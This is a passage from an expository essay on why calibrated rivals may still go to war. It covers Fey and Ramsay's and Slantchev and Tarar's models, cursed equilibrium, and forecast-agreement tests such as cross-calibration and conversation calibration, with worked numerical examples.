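5. Add the two averages. Exactly one side wins each war, so the average forecasts sum to 1, and so do the average settlement shares. This gives 1 − (average costs) ≥ 1, which is impossible if fighting costs anything.

Step 5 takes the rule that calibrated agents have an average excess of zero and applies it only to the wars. In the 800 disputes, each agent's forecast of 0.8 is an average over a different set of disputes. Once both agents know war is coming, they are averaging over the same 200 disputes, so their forecasts must sum to 1.

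The argument also holds if the sides choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choices. Standing firm then changes a side's outcome only when the other side also stands firm, and averaging over those cases gives the same contradiction. The size of the initial disagreement doesn't matter either, so an excess of 0.8 is no more dangerous here than one of 0.1.

Calibration supplies the common prior. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) shows that two forecasters can both be calibrated about the same outcomes exactly when some common prior could have produced their forecasts. If both are calibrated, how often each pair of forecasts occurs with each result can serve as that prior. If they can't both be calibrated, an outsider could make a profit by offering them bets that both would accept. The link comes from the no-trade theorem of the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey,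 which is also a forerunner of Fey and Ramsay's result. Under the theorem, two traders with a common prior can't both gain, by their own estimates, from exchanging a risky asset when each knows that the other expects to gain too.

The assumption of consistent information is harder to satisfy. Fey and Ramsay describe four situations with probabilities of 2/8, 3/8, 2/8 and 1/8, in which side 1 wins only in the second and fourth. Side 1 recognises the second situation when it occurs. When the first or third occurs, side 1 still thinks it might be in the second, because it fails to infer that it would recognise the second. It therefore gives itself a 3/5 chance of winning in two situations where it is certain to lose. Side 2 knows only that the fourth situation has not occurred, and gives itself a 4/7 chance of winning. If the costs of war are low enough and the settlement terms are suitable,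 both sides fight.

A record of forecasts would expose side 1 in this example, because it would lose every contest that it rated at 3/5. But miscalibration doesn't always lead to war in the model. Fey and Ramsay prove that the theorem also covers leaders who ignore unwelcome news or fail to learn from silence, as long as these lapses follow a certain pattern. (For any two situations, the possibilities that a leader considers in one must either include all those considered in the other, or be included in them, or have none in common.)

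### Can one side impose peace?

Slantchev and Tarar accept the mathematics but reject the model because it lets one side impose a peace that the other finds worse than war. Suppose that each side has a 50% chance of winning and would lose a quarter of the prize's value by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives 0.8 of the prize to side 1 and 0.2 to side 2. Both sides know all of this. Side 2 would rather fight than take 0.2, but if side 1 chooses to negotiate, side 2 has to accept. The theorem correctly predicts peace, but the peace results from side 1's power to impose the settlement, not from either side's beliefs.

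A state can't always refuse a war the way a trader can refuse a bad deal and keep what it has. Slantchev and Tarar note that Saddam Hussein could not stop the invasion of Iraq by declining to fight.

They also doubt that willingness to fight is as informative as Alice's willingness to play. Alice has no reason to offer a bet with a bad roll, because Bob might accept. In a crisis, a weak state can gain by appearing ready to fight if its opponent makes concessions to avoid war. Threats from strong and weak states may therefore look alike. To prove its strength, a strong state has to do something a weak one would not dare to copy, which usually means running a real risk of war.

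### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Slantchev and Tarar use a standard bargaining model to show how war can start. A proposer offers a responder a share of the prize, and the responder either accepts or fights. The responder knows whether it is strong or weak, but the proposer knows only the probability, q, that the responder is strong.

Suppose a strong responder wins with probability 0.75, a weak one wins with probability 0.25, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

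1. A strong responder expects 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 from war, so it accepts any share of at least 0.65. A weak one accepts any share of at least 0.15.
2. If the proposer offers 0.65, both types accept and it keeps 0.35.
3. If it offers 0.15, a weak responder accepts and the proposer keeps 0.85. A strong responder fights, and the proposer gets 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. On average the low offer is worth 0.85(1 − q) + 0.15q, or 0.85 − 0.7q.
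4. The low offer is better when 0.85 − 0.7q > 0.35, which means when q is below about 0.71.

In general, the threshold is the difference between the two types' chances of winning, divided by the sum of that difference and both sides' costs. Higher costs make the low offer less attractive. Costs of 0.25 each would lower the threshold to 0.5.

| Chance that the responder is strong | Proposer's win forecast | Excess if the responder is strong | Value of the low offer to the proposer | Value of the high offer to the proposer | Disputes that end in war |
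|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.35 | none |

All the beliefs in the table are calibrated. The proposer's forecast equals the share of these disputes it would win if it fought all of them, though it wins only a quarter of the wars it does fight. The proposer knows that only a strong responder will reject the low offer, and it has taken into account what it would lose by fighting one. It makes the offer anyway because a weak responder would accept.

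War becomes more common in the first three rows as the disagreement gets smaller. The excess is large when the proposer thinks a strong responder is unlikely, but then strong responders are rare. At q = 0.7, the excess of 0.15 is less than the total cost of fighting, 0.2, so a bargaining range exists. Both sides would be better off with any division that gives the responder between 0.65 and 0.7 than with a war. The proposer instead accepts a 70% chance of war, because this raises its expected payoff from 0.35 to 0.36.

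In this example, the agents always go to war when the excess is larger than the costs. They can also go to war when it is smaller, because the proposer may not offer a division that both sides would accept.

### The hot line

Once the responder rejects the low offer, the proposer knows that the responder is strong. The proposer would now rather concede 0.65 and keep 0.35 than fight for an expected 0.15, but the model doesn't allow it to make another offer. Fey and Ramsay therefore say that the rules of the game lock the two sides into war. By the time the war begins, both sides put the proposer's chance of winning at 0.25 and the responder's at 0.75. If they had a hot line, one of them would call with a proposal that the other would accept.

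Slantchev and Tarar reply that one rejection may not settle the matter. Suppose the responder is equally likely to be strong, moderate or weak, with chances of winning of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The proposer's best opening offer is still 0.15, which only the weak type accepts. After a rejection, it considers the other two types equally likely. If it could make one more final offer, it would offer 0.4, which a moderate responder accepts and a strong one rejects. That gamble is worth 0.375 to the proposer, while a safe offer of 0.65 would leave it with 0.35. It would still risk a war after learning from the rejection. (The example leaves out one complication: a weak responder that expected a second offer might reject the first.)

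Slantchev and Tarar also consider a hot line that stays open forever. Whenever the responder chooses war, a proposer that likes the status quo can resume the talks. War then never happens, but the proposer never concedes anything, even to an opponent it knows to be strong, because a threat of war has no force if the other side can always postpone the war. They conclude that a sensible model of a crisis needs a point at which talking stops, and that real crises often have one.

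The theorem also depends on the assumption that neither side gains by making the other back down. In Slantchev and Tarar's (2010) *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"*, side 1 gains a small extra amount, ε, if it stands firm and side 2 then chooses to settle. If side 2 fights instead, side 1 loses an amount L compared with settling. Side 1 stands firm if the probability that side 2 will fight is below

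ε/(ε + L).

Slantchev and Tarar stress that any positive ε, however small, makes war possible again. But under the formula, a small departure from the assumption permits only rare wars. If ε is 0.01 and L is 0.3, side 1 stands firm only when the chance of war is below 3.2%.

Larger rewards for standing firm can cause war without any disagreement. Fey and Ramsay describe two sides that know they are evenly matched. If only one stands firm, it takes the whole prize, and if both negotiate, they share it equally. As long as the damage from war to each side is worth less than half the prize, each does better by standing firm whatever the other does, so they fight. Fey and Ramsay exclude rewards of this kind because they want a model in which only joint overoptimism could cause a war.

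### War without joint overoptimism

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, drop the assumption that either side can force a settlement and use models in which either side can start a war. They conclude that joint overoptimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

In one example, peace gives each side half the prize. A new weapon has appeared, and each side is equally likely to be one of three types. Type A can attack with the weapon, type B can only defend against it, and type C can do neither. Each side knows only its own type.

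| Type | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Win forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.567 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.367 |

The forecasts are averages over the three possible opponents, so they are calibrated. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, types A and B both expect about 0.517 from war, more than half the prize. Yet in the only equilibrium, A attacks and B doesn't.

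This is because a side's choice matters only if its opponent is not going to attack anyway. Type B's high forecast comes from its advantage over type A, but type A attacks regardless of what B does. B's decision therefore matters only against another B or a C, where its chance of winning is just 0.5. Type A's decision also matters only against B and C, where its average chance is 0.6.

| Types | Excess | Outcome |
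|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.133 | war |
| A and B | 0.133 | war |
| B and B | 0.133 | peace |
| A and C | −0.067 | war |
| B and C | −0.067 | peace |
| C and C | −0.267 | peace |

Two B types stay at peace even though they are jointly overoptimistic by more than the total cost of fighting. A and B are jointly overoptimistic by the same amount, but they go to war. A and C also fight, even though they are jointly pessimistic.

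War can start even when neither side initially prefers it to the settlement. In another example, types A and B each have a 0.65 chance of beating C, and all other pairs are even. A and B therefore forecast a 0.55 chance of winning, and C forecasts 0.4. If fighting costs each side 0.1, every type expects less from war than the 0.5 it gets from the settlement. Fey and Ramsay call such a side pessimistic, although the forecasts of two A types still add up to 1.1, an excess of 0.1. One equilibrium is peaceful. In another, types A and B attack because they expect the other side's A and B types to attack too. Their decision then matters only against a C, where attacking is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, more than the settlement. War breaks out unless both sides are type C, so its probability is 8/9.

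This second equilibrium depends on each side expecting the other to attack, and every type would be better off in the peaceful equilibrium. The second equilibrium's existence shows that war between such sides is possible, but not that it is likely.

The result reverses if the rules of the dice game change in the same way, so that either player can force a game. A player with a 4 or more will do so. A player with a 3 then knows that the decision matters only if the opponent has a 3 or less, in which case a 3 never loses, so this player also forces a game. The same argument then applies to a 2. At least 35 of the 36 combinations end in a game, with two 1s the only possible exception, whereas none did when both players had to agree. Alice and Bob have the same information and the same calibrated forecasts in both versions.

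Fey and Ramsay prove two general results for conflicts that either side can start, when the terms of peace don't depend on the sides' behaviour. If there is any situation in which even one side expects more from war than from peace, every equilibrium carries some risk of war. And whenever an equilibrium includes wars between two sides that both expect to gain, it also includes wars in which at least one side does not. (Both results are for strategies without randomisation.)

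Those results leave out bargaining over the terms, which is central to Slantchev and Tarar's model. Fey and Ramsay therefore also study a take-it-or-leave-it offer when each side knows only its own strength. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong side beats a weak one 90% of the time, equal sides have even odds, and fighting costs each side 0.05 of the prize. A strong side then forecasts a 0.7 chance of winning, and a weak side 0.3. When a weak proposer faces a strong responder, their forecasts sum to exactly 1, so they agree about the odds, but they still fight. To satisfy a strong responder, the proposer would have to settle for at most 0.15 of the prize. If it instead asks for just under 0.55, a weak responder will accept and a strong one will fight, which gives the proposer about 0.3 on average.

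Fey and Ramsay also criticize the definition of optimism. Slantchev and Tarar say that war occurs in their model if and only if both sides are optimistic, but they call the proposer optimistic when q is below the threshold at which it makes the low offer, which makes the claim true by definition. When Fey and Ramsay add a very small amount of private information on the proposer's side, war and optimism no longer match exactly, but the low offers and the wars still occur. Their criticism therefore weakens the claim about optimism more than the account of how private information leads to war.

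### Neglecting what the opponent's choice reveals

All the equilibria so far assume that agents draw the right conclusions from each other's behaviour, but people often don't. Bidders for an object of uncertain value, such as an oil field, tend to win when they have overestimated it. They lose money if they forget this when they bid, a mistake known as the winner's curse. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) generalises this mistake in a model where each player correctly predicts how often others will take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on the others' private information.

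In the original dice game, a player who makes this mistake completely knows that Bob will agree to play half the time, but she treats his roll as equally likely to be any number even when he agrees. She and Bob both agree to play when they roll a 4 or more, so a quarter of all combinations of rolls lead to a game from which neither gains on average. Her forecasts of how often her roll will beat his and how often he will agree are both calibrated. Her mistake is about how the two are connected, so testing each forecast separately would not reveal it.

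Partial neglect can be enough to cause a war. Let χ be the degree of neglect, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. In the 800 disputes, an agent with a strong report and a willing opponent should estimate its chance of winning at 0.5, but neglect changes its estimate to 0.8χ + 0.5(1 − χ). If an agent that fights loses 0.1 whether or not it wins, and the alternative is an equal split, it fights when its estimate exceeds 0.6, meaning χ is above one third. Both agents then fight in the 200 disputes where both reports are strong.

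*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) describes a similar mistake about the spoils of war. Each side is equally likely to be rich, with resources worth 1, or poor, with none. The winner takes everything both sides own, minus a cost. Suppose a rich side beats a poor one 90% of the time, equal sides have even odds, and the cost is 0.05. A rich side correctly gives itself a 0.7 chance of winning and correctly expects average spoils of 1.45. If it multiplies the two, war seems to be worth 1.015, slightly more than the 1 it has in peace. But the spoils are larger only when the opponent is also rich, and a rich opponent is harder to beat. War is therefore worth about 0.915, so the rich side overvalues it even though its forecast of winning is accurate.

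Experiments have found behaviour of this kind. In *No Trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007) set up a bargaining game in which rational players should never trade, but people traded between 16% and 32% of the time. A model with neglect explained some of their behaviour. Language models can make the mistake too. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) simulated auctions with GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-4o bid so high that winners lost money on average in every sealed-bid treatment in which they paid their own bid.

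Neglect doesn't always make conflict more likely. In *The Compromise Game*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2009) tested a contest in which either player could start a fight that the stronger would win. If both compromised, each received an intermediate payoff. Rational players always fight in this game, for much the same reason that players with low rolls force a game when either can do so, but the participants often compromised. A player who failed to see that a compromising opponent is probably weak had less reason to fight.

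Participants who moved second fought more often than those who moved first. This may be because the second mover has already seen the opponent compromise, while the first mover has to imagine it. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) draws a similar distinction in its model of auctions, where bidders learn from seeing rivals drop out but neglect what future events would reveal. On this account, an agent might respond correctly when it sees an opponent mobilise but fail to allow for that possibility when it plans.

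Eyster and Rabin's model also assumes that players correctly predict how often their opponents take each action. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) studies the same mistake without this assumption, examining what players might do if they know only that everyone makes it. This approach may suit war better than it suits repeated auctions, because two opponents may have had few earlier conflicts from which to learn each other's habits.

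### Which assumptions decide the dispute

The two versions of the dice game, each with and without neglect, give four different results from the same calibrated forecasts.

| Rule | Players draw the right inference | Players neglect it completely |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree to play | 0 of 36 combinations | 9 of 36 |
| Either can force a game | at least 35 of 36 | 27 of 36 |

Whether the agents fight depends more on the rule for starting a fight than on whether they draw the inference. If both sides must consent, agents that reason well never fight, and neglecting the inference causes some fights. If either side can start a fight, agents that reason well almost always fight, and neglecting the inference prevents some fights.

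The second rule fits most wars better, because a country under attack can't keep the peace by refusing to take part. But states, unlike the dice players, have something to bargain over. A threatened state can offer better terms, so the outcome depends on whether it knows how much to offer, whether a weak opponent can pass for a strong one, and whether it can make another offer after a rejection. Slantchev and Tarar's model is more realistic on the first two points. Whether a state can make another offer varies from crisis to crisis, and Fey and Ramsay's hot line would prevent some of the wars in the model with two types of responder.

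The dispute is partly about what counts as a war caused by joint overoptimism. Fey and Ramsay require both sides to expect a gain when the fighting starts. Under the assumptions of the 2007 theorem, calibrated agents that reason correctly don't fight such wars. Slantchev and Tarar count a war if overoptimism at the start of the crisis led one side to demand too much. Calibrated agents can fight wars of this kind often, as in the example where 70% of disputes end in war.

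Slantchev and Tarar's standard is more useful for preventing wars, because it identifies a change that would have stopped them. If the proposer knew the responder's strength, it would offer exactly 0.65 or 0.15, and the responder would accept. But removing the private information wouldn't prevent every war. Fey and Ramsay suggest that Germany may have fought in 1914 less because its leaders were confident than because they expected Russia to grow stronger within a year or two. Two sides that agree about today's odds can still fight for that reason if the side gaining strength can't credibly promise not to use it later.

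## Which stronger forms of calibration would remove the disagreement?

Ordinary calibration compares each agent's forecasts with its own results, so it can't detect a disagreement between two agents. A stricter test can either cover a narrower set of contests or use the other agent's forecasts as well.

### Choosing the contests

The rule that two calibrated agents have an average excess of zero holds only if both records cover the same contests. Suppose each agent put its chance of winning at 0.9 in 100 contests and won 90. Ten of the 100 were against the other agent, and the rest were against weaker opponents. Each agent won 5 of the 10 shared contests and 85 of the other 90, so both records are perfectly calibrated, but the excess was 0.8 in every shared contest. If the two records had covered the same contests, both agents could have said 0.9 in at most 11.1% of them.

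Two agents can repeatedly disagree, each forecasting a 0.9 chance of beating the other, and both stay calibrated. An agent with 100 contests at this forecast can lose 10 of them and be calibrated. Every shared contest is a loss for one of the two agents, so they can share up to 20 contests in which their forecasts sum to 1.8, an excess of 0.8. If a rival accounts for less than a fifth of each agent's record, calibration at 0.9 does not limit how often the two disagree.

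Both agents can be calibrated over every dispute between them and still be badly overconfident in the disputes that become wars. This happens if fighting breaks out only in the 200 of the 800 disputes where both reports are strong.

This kind of selection can also mislead only one side. In Slantchev and Tarar's bargaining model, the proposer is overconfident in the wars it fights, while the strong responder's forecast is correct.

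Now suppose both agents are calibrated on the wars they fight against each other. Both records then cover the same contests, so the average excess over the wars is zero:

average of f1 over the wars + average of f2 over the wars = 1.

Joint overoptimism then can't be a requirement for war. If every war needed an excess larger than the costs of fighting, the average excess over the wars would be positive, and at least one agent would be miscalibrated on them. Half of the wars could still have an excess of 0.2, as long as the other half averaged −0.2. But in wars with a negative excess the sides would be jointly pessimistic, so those wars would need a different explanation, such as each side's fear that the other will attack anyway.

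An agent can meet this condition without hearing from its opponent, but it has to forecast its chance of winning *if the dispute becomes a war*, as players in the dice game should when an opponent agrees to play. For an agent with a strong report, that chance is 0.5 if opponents with weak reports always settle. If those opponents fought too, the agent would win 400 of 500 wars, so the correct forecast would be 0.8. The right forecast depends on how the opponent decides when to fight, so a record of past wars becomes misleading if the opponent changes its policy. The record also stops growing if the agents succeed, because agents that put their chances at 0.5 in those 200 disputes would settle, and there would be no new wars to test whether they were still right.

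### Cross-calibration

A tester can also sort contests by what both agents forecast. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed this in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* as a way to tell real experts from charlatans. Suppose one forecaster repeatedly gives a rise in unemployment a 40% chance when another gives it 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if this disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster must fail the test.

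Two agents are cross-calibrated with each other if, among all contests with a given pair of forecasts (f1, f2),

agent 1 wins a share f1, and agent 2 wins a share f2.

Exactly one agent wins each contest, so f1 + f2 = 1. The excess is therefore zero for every pair of forecasts that occurs, not only on average. Both agents in the 800 disputes fail this test, because each wins only half of the 200 disputes in which both forecast 0.8.

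*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) defines cross-calibration for one forecaster with respect to another. If only one agent meets this condition, the two can still disagree. In the earlier example, the stronger agent 2 receives no reports and always forecasts 0.8. Agent 1's forecasts are exactly right given agent 2's, so agent 1 is cross-calibrated. But the excess is still 0.6 whenever agent 1 also forecasts 0.8.

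Feinberg and Stewart's full test allows for rounding and runs over an endless sequence of periods:

1. The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, for example ten intervals of width 0.1.
2. In each period, all forecasters simultaneously name the interval that they think contains the probability of the event.
3. At the end of the period, everyone sees the outcome and the intervals that the others named.
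4. The tester groups the periods by the combination of intervals. A forecaster passes if, for every combination that recurs without end, the long-run frequency of the event lies in the interval that it named.

A forecaster who knows the true probability in every period passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. The test is also much harder to cheat than ordinary calibration. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass the ordinary test on every possible sequence of outcomes by randomising its forecasts in a suitable way. Under cross-calibration, if one of the other forecasters knows the true probabilities, any strategy that an ignorant forecaster might use will fail with probability 1 for all but a small set of true processes. ("Small" has a topological meaning here, which doesn't translate into a probability.)

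When nobody knows the true probabilities, one ignorant forecaster can still pass if it knows the others' strategies. But unless they coordinate their randomisation, two ignorant forecasters can both pass a strict version of the test only on a similarly small set of outcome sequences. The strict version assigns each border between intervals to only one of them, so it can fail a forecaster who is right. If the true probability rises towards a border without ever reaching it, the long-run frequency equals the border, which belongs to the next interval.

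Feinberg and Stewart show that two agents that both pass the test must name the same interval or neighbouring ones in all but finitely many periods, and the same interval if the test is the strict one. Forecasts in neighbouring intervals of width 0.1 can still differ by up to 0.2, so the tester needs narrower intervals when fighting costs little.

The larger weakness is the phrase "all but finitely many", because it sets no limit in advance. Two agents could be far apart in their first thousand crises and still pass, and a pair of forecasts that comes up only a few times never counts. This is a poor guarantee for war, since a single disagreement may be enough to start one. Feinberg and Stewart discuss a rival test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, which multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened and compares the products. This test does limit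 in advance the number of periods in which an ignorant forecaster can be far from the truth and still be likely to pass. But it only ranks the forecasters against each other, so it doesn't help if none of them is an expert.

Private information adds another difficulty, because the expert in these results knows the true probability, while each agent in the 800 disputes knows only part of what matters. If the agents announce their forecasts at the same time, each can base its forecast only on its own report. The two forecasts must add up to 1 whether both reports are strong or only one is, so neither forecast can change with the report. Both agents can therefore pass only by forecasting 0.5 in all 800 disputes.

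The agents would then agree every time, but only by ignoring what they know, which would worsen each agent's Brier score from 0.1 to 0.25. To agree without losing this accuracy, they need to hear each other's forecasts and revise their own.

### Conversation calibration

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies two parties who exchange forecasts before they act, such as a doctor and a predictive model that have different information about a patient. One party states a forecast, the other replies with its own, and they alternate until their latest forecasts differ by less than some tolerance ε. Both then see the outcome, and the next case begins.

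To apply this to contests, let both agents forecast a win by agent 1, so that they agree when they state the same number. In case t, let pₜ be the forecast that an agent states in round k, and let rₜ be the forecast that the other agent stated in the round before. Let yₜ be 1 if agent 1 wins and 0 if it loses. The agent is conversation-calibrated if, for every round k in which it speaks and every pair of values v and v′,

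Σ (pₜ − yₜ) = 0, summed over all cases that reach round k with pₜ = v and rₜ = v′.

Cross-calibration can be applied to one step of a conversation. The agent's forecasts must be calibrated given the other agent's latest forecast, but not necessarily given everything both have said so far. For example, when the other agent has just said 30% and this agent answers 40%, agent 1 must win 40% of the time. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would also be calibrated given the whole conversation, but ordinary algorithms can meet the weaker requirement.

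A short exchange is enough to settle the 800 disputes. In the table, each number is the speaker's forecast of its own victory.

| Agent 1's report | Agent 2's report | Disputes | Agent 1 opens | Agent 2 answers | Agent 1 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | strong | 200 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| strong | weak | 300 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| weak | strong | 300 | 0 | 1 | (already agreed) |

In the first row, agent 2 also gave itself a 0.8 chance before the exchange. When it hears agent 1 say 0.8, it learns that both reports are strong. Agent 2 wins only 100 of the 200 such disputes, so it answers 0.5. Agent 1 can infer from this answer that agent 2's report is strong, because agent 2 would have said 0 if its report were weak. Agent 1 therefore moves to 0.5 as well.

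Both forecasts have moved from 80% to 50%, so the excess has fallen from 0.6 to zero. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, both now prefer a settlement that gives each of them anything between 0.4 and 0.6. Unlike the pair that always forecasts 0.5, these agents have also become more accurate, with their Brier scores improving from 0.1 to 0.0625.

### How many rounds agreement can take

Other conversations can last longer. Collina and colleagues prove that if both parties are conversation-calibrated over a long enough record, then in all but a share δ of cases they come within ε of each other after at most

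1/(ε²δ) rounds.

In a contest, ε is the largest excess that can remain. With ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1/(0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 rounds. In at least nine disputes out of ten, the agents would bring the excess below 0.1 within 1,000 messages. The proof keeps track of the average squared error of the forecasts:

1. Take the cases in which one agent says v′ and the other answers v, where v and v′ are at least ε apart.
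2. The answer is calibrated given v′, so agent 1 wins a share v of these cases.
3. The average squared error of v is therefore lower than that of v′ by (v − v′)², which is at least ε².
4. While at least a share δ of all cases remain unsettled, each new round lowers the average squared error over all cases by at least ε²δ.
5. The average squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

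If the opening forecast is calibrated, its average squared error is at most 0.25, so the same steps give a smaller limit of about 250 rounds.

These figures are for the worst case, and two computer programs could exchange 1,000 numbers almost instantly. The number of cases is a bigger obstacle. Collina and colleagues give a method that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whatever the other party does and however the cases arise. The record length that guarantees agreement is proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³). For ε = δ = 0.1, that is a billion cases multiplied by a constant. With a record of this length, the proven limit is 2,000 rounds, and it approaches 1,000 as the record grows. A shorter record may be enough in practice, but no two states will ever fight even a thousand wars with each other.

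Agents with a correct common prior don't need the record, because they are conversation-calibrated from the start. Collina and colleagues show that two such agents agree within 3/(ε²δ) rounds in a single conversation, with probability at least 1 − δ. With the same values of ε and δ, that is 3,000 rounds.

The result also extends to more than two parties. With n parties, the limit is 2n/(ε²δ) rounds. It is enough for one party to be conversation-calibrated with each of the others, and each of them with it. In a dispute among several states, a mediator could be that party.

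### Exchanging proposals instead of probabilities

Negotiators seldom quote probabilities to each other. They are more likely to say what they think should be done, and Collina and colleagues have a version of conversation calibration for this. Each party names only the action that its forecast makes best, such as a treatment for the patient. The condition becomes

Σ (pₜ − yₜ) = 0, summed over all cases in which the party names action a just after the other named a′.

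The party's forecasts may vary within such a group, as long as they are right on average. The two agree when each thinks, by its own forecast, that the other's proposal is at most ε worse than its own. They reach agreement within 1/(εδ) rounds in all but a share δ of cases, which is 100 rounds for ε = δ = 0.1. For a finite record, the proven limit is one round more. Agreement is faster because each round without it now raises the average payoff by at least ε, whereas before it lowered the squared error by only ε². The record can also be shorter, as its length grows in proportion to 1/(ε²δ²). For the same ε and δ, that is 10,000 cases before accounting for the number of actions and possible outcomes.

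This version assumes that both parties judge actions by the same known measure of value, which opponents in a conflict do not. A doctor and a diagnostic model both want the patient to recover, but in a conflict one side's victory is the other's defeat. The two sides could instead judge actions by their total payoff, but fighting always reduces that total, so both would propose peace in every dispute. Those proposals would tell them nothing about each other's information, and they would still have to agree on terms. The action version suits two advisers of one government better than two governments.

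Even parties with a shared goal can agree on an action and disagree about the odds. Shi and colleagues construct a case with three hidden facts, b1, b2 and b3, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice knows b1 and b3, and Bob knows b2. The probability of the event they are forecasting is

0.5 + 0.20 × b1 + 0.15 × b1b2 + 0.10 × b1b2b3.

Suppose b1 and b3 are +1 and b2 is −1, so the event's probability is 0.45. If the two exchange probabilities, Alice says 0.7, because the terms involving b2 average out for her. Bob works out b1 from this and answers 0.55. Alice then works out b2 and arrives at 0.45. If they instead say only whether the event is more likely than not, Alice says yes. Bob's forecast is again 0.55, so he also says yes. He would have said yes whatever b2 was, so Alice learns nothing and repeats her answer. Their shared answer is wrong in this case, as it is in a quarter of all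 cases.

If the event is a victory for Alice's side, she gives herself a 0.7 chance of winning and Bob gives himself 0.45, which add up to 1.15. They agree that she is the favourite, but the excess of 0.15 over 1 remains however many rounds they continue. If their combined losses from fighting were below 0.15, there would be no division that both preferred to war.

Shi and colleagues also tested both kinds of message on language models that saw different views of the same maze and had to solve it together. Asking the models to state probabilities often helped no more than asking them to propose moves. When the researchers corrected the stated probabilities using past results, every model they tested performed better. The models shared a goal, so the experiment doesn't show what rivals would do.

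The correction works because a steady distortion doesn't destroy information. If an agent always overstates its distance from 0.5 by half, it says 0.8 when its evidence supports 0.7, and anyone who has its record can convert the 0.8 back to 0.7. Shi and colleagues prove that this also works if the agent leans towards whatever the previous speaker said, as long as different beliefs still lead to different statements. An exchange can therefore succeed even when the stated forecasts are miscalibrated, if they have a consistent meaning that the other side knows.

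### Aumann's theorem

These protocols build on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem. If two agents have a common prior and their forecasts of an event are common knowledge, the forecasts must be equal. Common knowledge means that each agent knows both forecasts, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) gives the usual summary that such agents can't agree to disagree.

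The reasoning is close to that of the no-war theorem. If two forecasts are common knowledge, both agents can recognise a group of possible contests in which they always make those forecasts. Within that group, f1 is the share of contests that agent 1 wins and f2 is the share that agent 2 wins, so f1 + f2 = 1. In the 800 disputes, both agents can forecast 0.8 because neither can recognise the 200 disputes with two strong reports. If they announce these forecasts, the announcements become common knowledge, but by then neither agent still believes 0.8.

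Aumann's theorem doesn't specify how long agents must talk before they agree. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that agents who keep exchanging forecasts agree after a finite number of rounds, if there are finitely many possible situations. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages are enough for agents to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however complicated the prior is. Collina and colleagues obtain the same rate assuming only calibration.

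Real agents rarely have perfect common knowledge, since a message may go astray or one side may doubt that the other understood it. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure how much disagreement this allows. Consider a group of contests in which the agents make a particular pair of forecasts, with exceptions in at most a share e of the group. Suppose each agent can recognise the group approximately, and the contests that it wrongly includes or leaves out number at most d times the size of the group. The two forecasts of the same event can then differ by no more than

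(2d + e)/(1 + d),

provided that 3d + 2e is at most 1. If d and e are both 0.05, the excess is at most 0.143. If both are 0.1, it is at most 0.273. For two sides that together lose 0.2 by fighting, the first figure guarantees a bargaining range and the second doesn't. The agents in the 800 disputes are nowhere near these conditions. Agent 1 can recognise its own strong reports, but it has 500 of them, and the group with two strong reports contains only 200 disputes. The 300 extra disputes give a d of 1.5.

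Pawlowitsch and colleagues also consider agents who keep exchanging forecasts over a noisy channel, which adds a random error to every message. For evenly matched sides, the average squared gap between their forecasts eventually falls to no more than the standard deviation of the errors. Errors of about 0.01 therefore allow a typical gap of up to 0.1, though actual gaps may be much smaller. The result holds for any distribution of random errors, but it assumes the sender tries to transmit its real forecast.

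### Agreement without knowledge

Two agents can agree and still know much less than they would if they shared their information. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example equivalent to flipping two fair coins. Alice sees one coin, Bob sees the other, and the event occurs if the coins differ. Whatever they see, both give the event a 50% chance, and exchanging forecasts doesn't change that. If they told each other what they saw, they would know whether the event occurs.

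If the event decided a contest, the excess would be zero and the two could easily settle. But their forecasts would no longer agree if Alice's spies discovered Bob's coin. She would know who was going to win, while he would still say 50%, so the excess would become +0.5 or −0.5.

*Collaborative Prediction* also gives a stronger condition under which agents pool what they know. The condition groups cases by an agent's own forecast and the other agent's latest forecast. Within each group, no rule from a chosen class that uses only the agent's own information may have a lower squared error than the agent's forecasts. If both agents meet this condition, their final forecasts are at least as accurate as the best rule in a class that uses both agents' information. This guarantee requires that whenever such a joint rule beats a constant guess, some rule based on one agent's information alone also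 beats a constant guess. The coin example violates that requirement because neither coin alone helps predict the outcome. Agents that only want to avoid war don't need the stronger condition, since a bargaining range depends on whether they agree and not on how much they know.

### What the conditions demand

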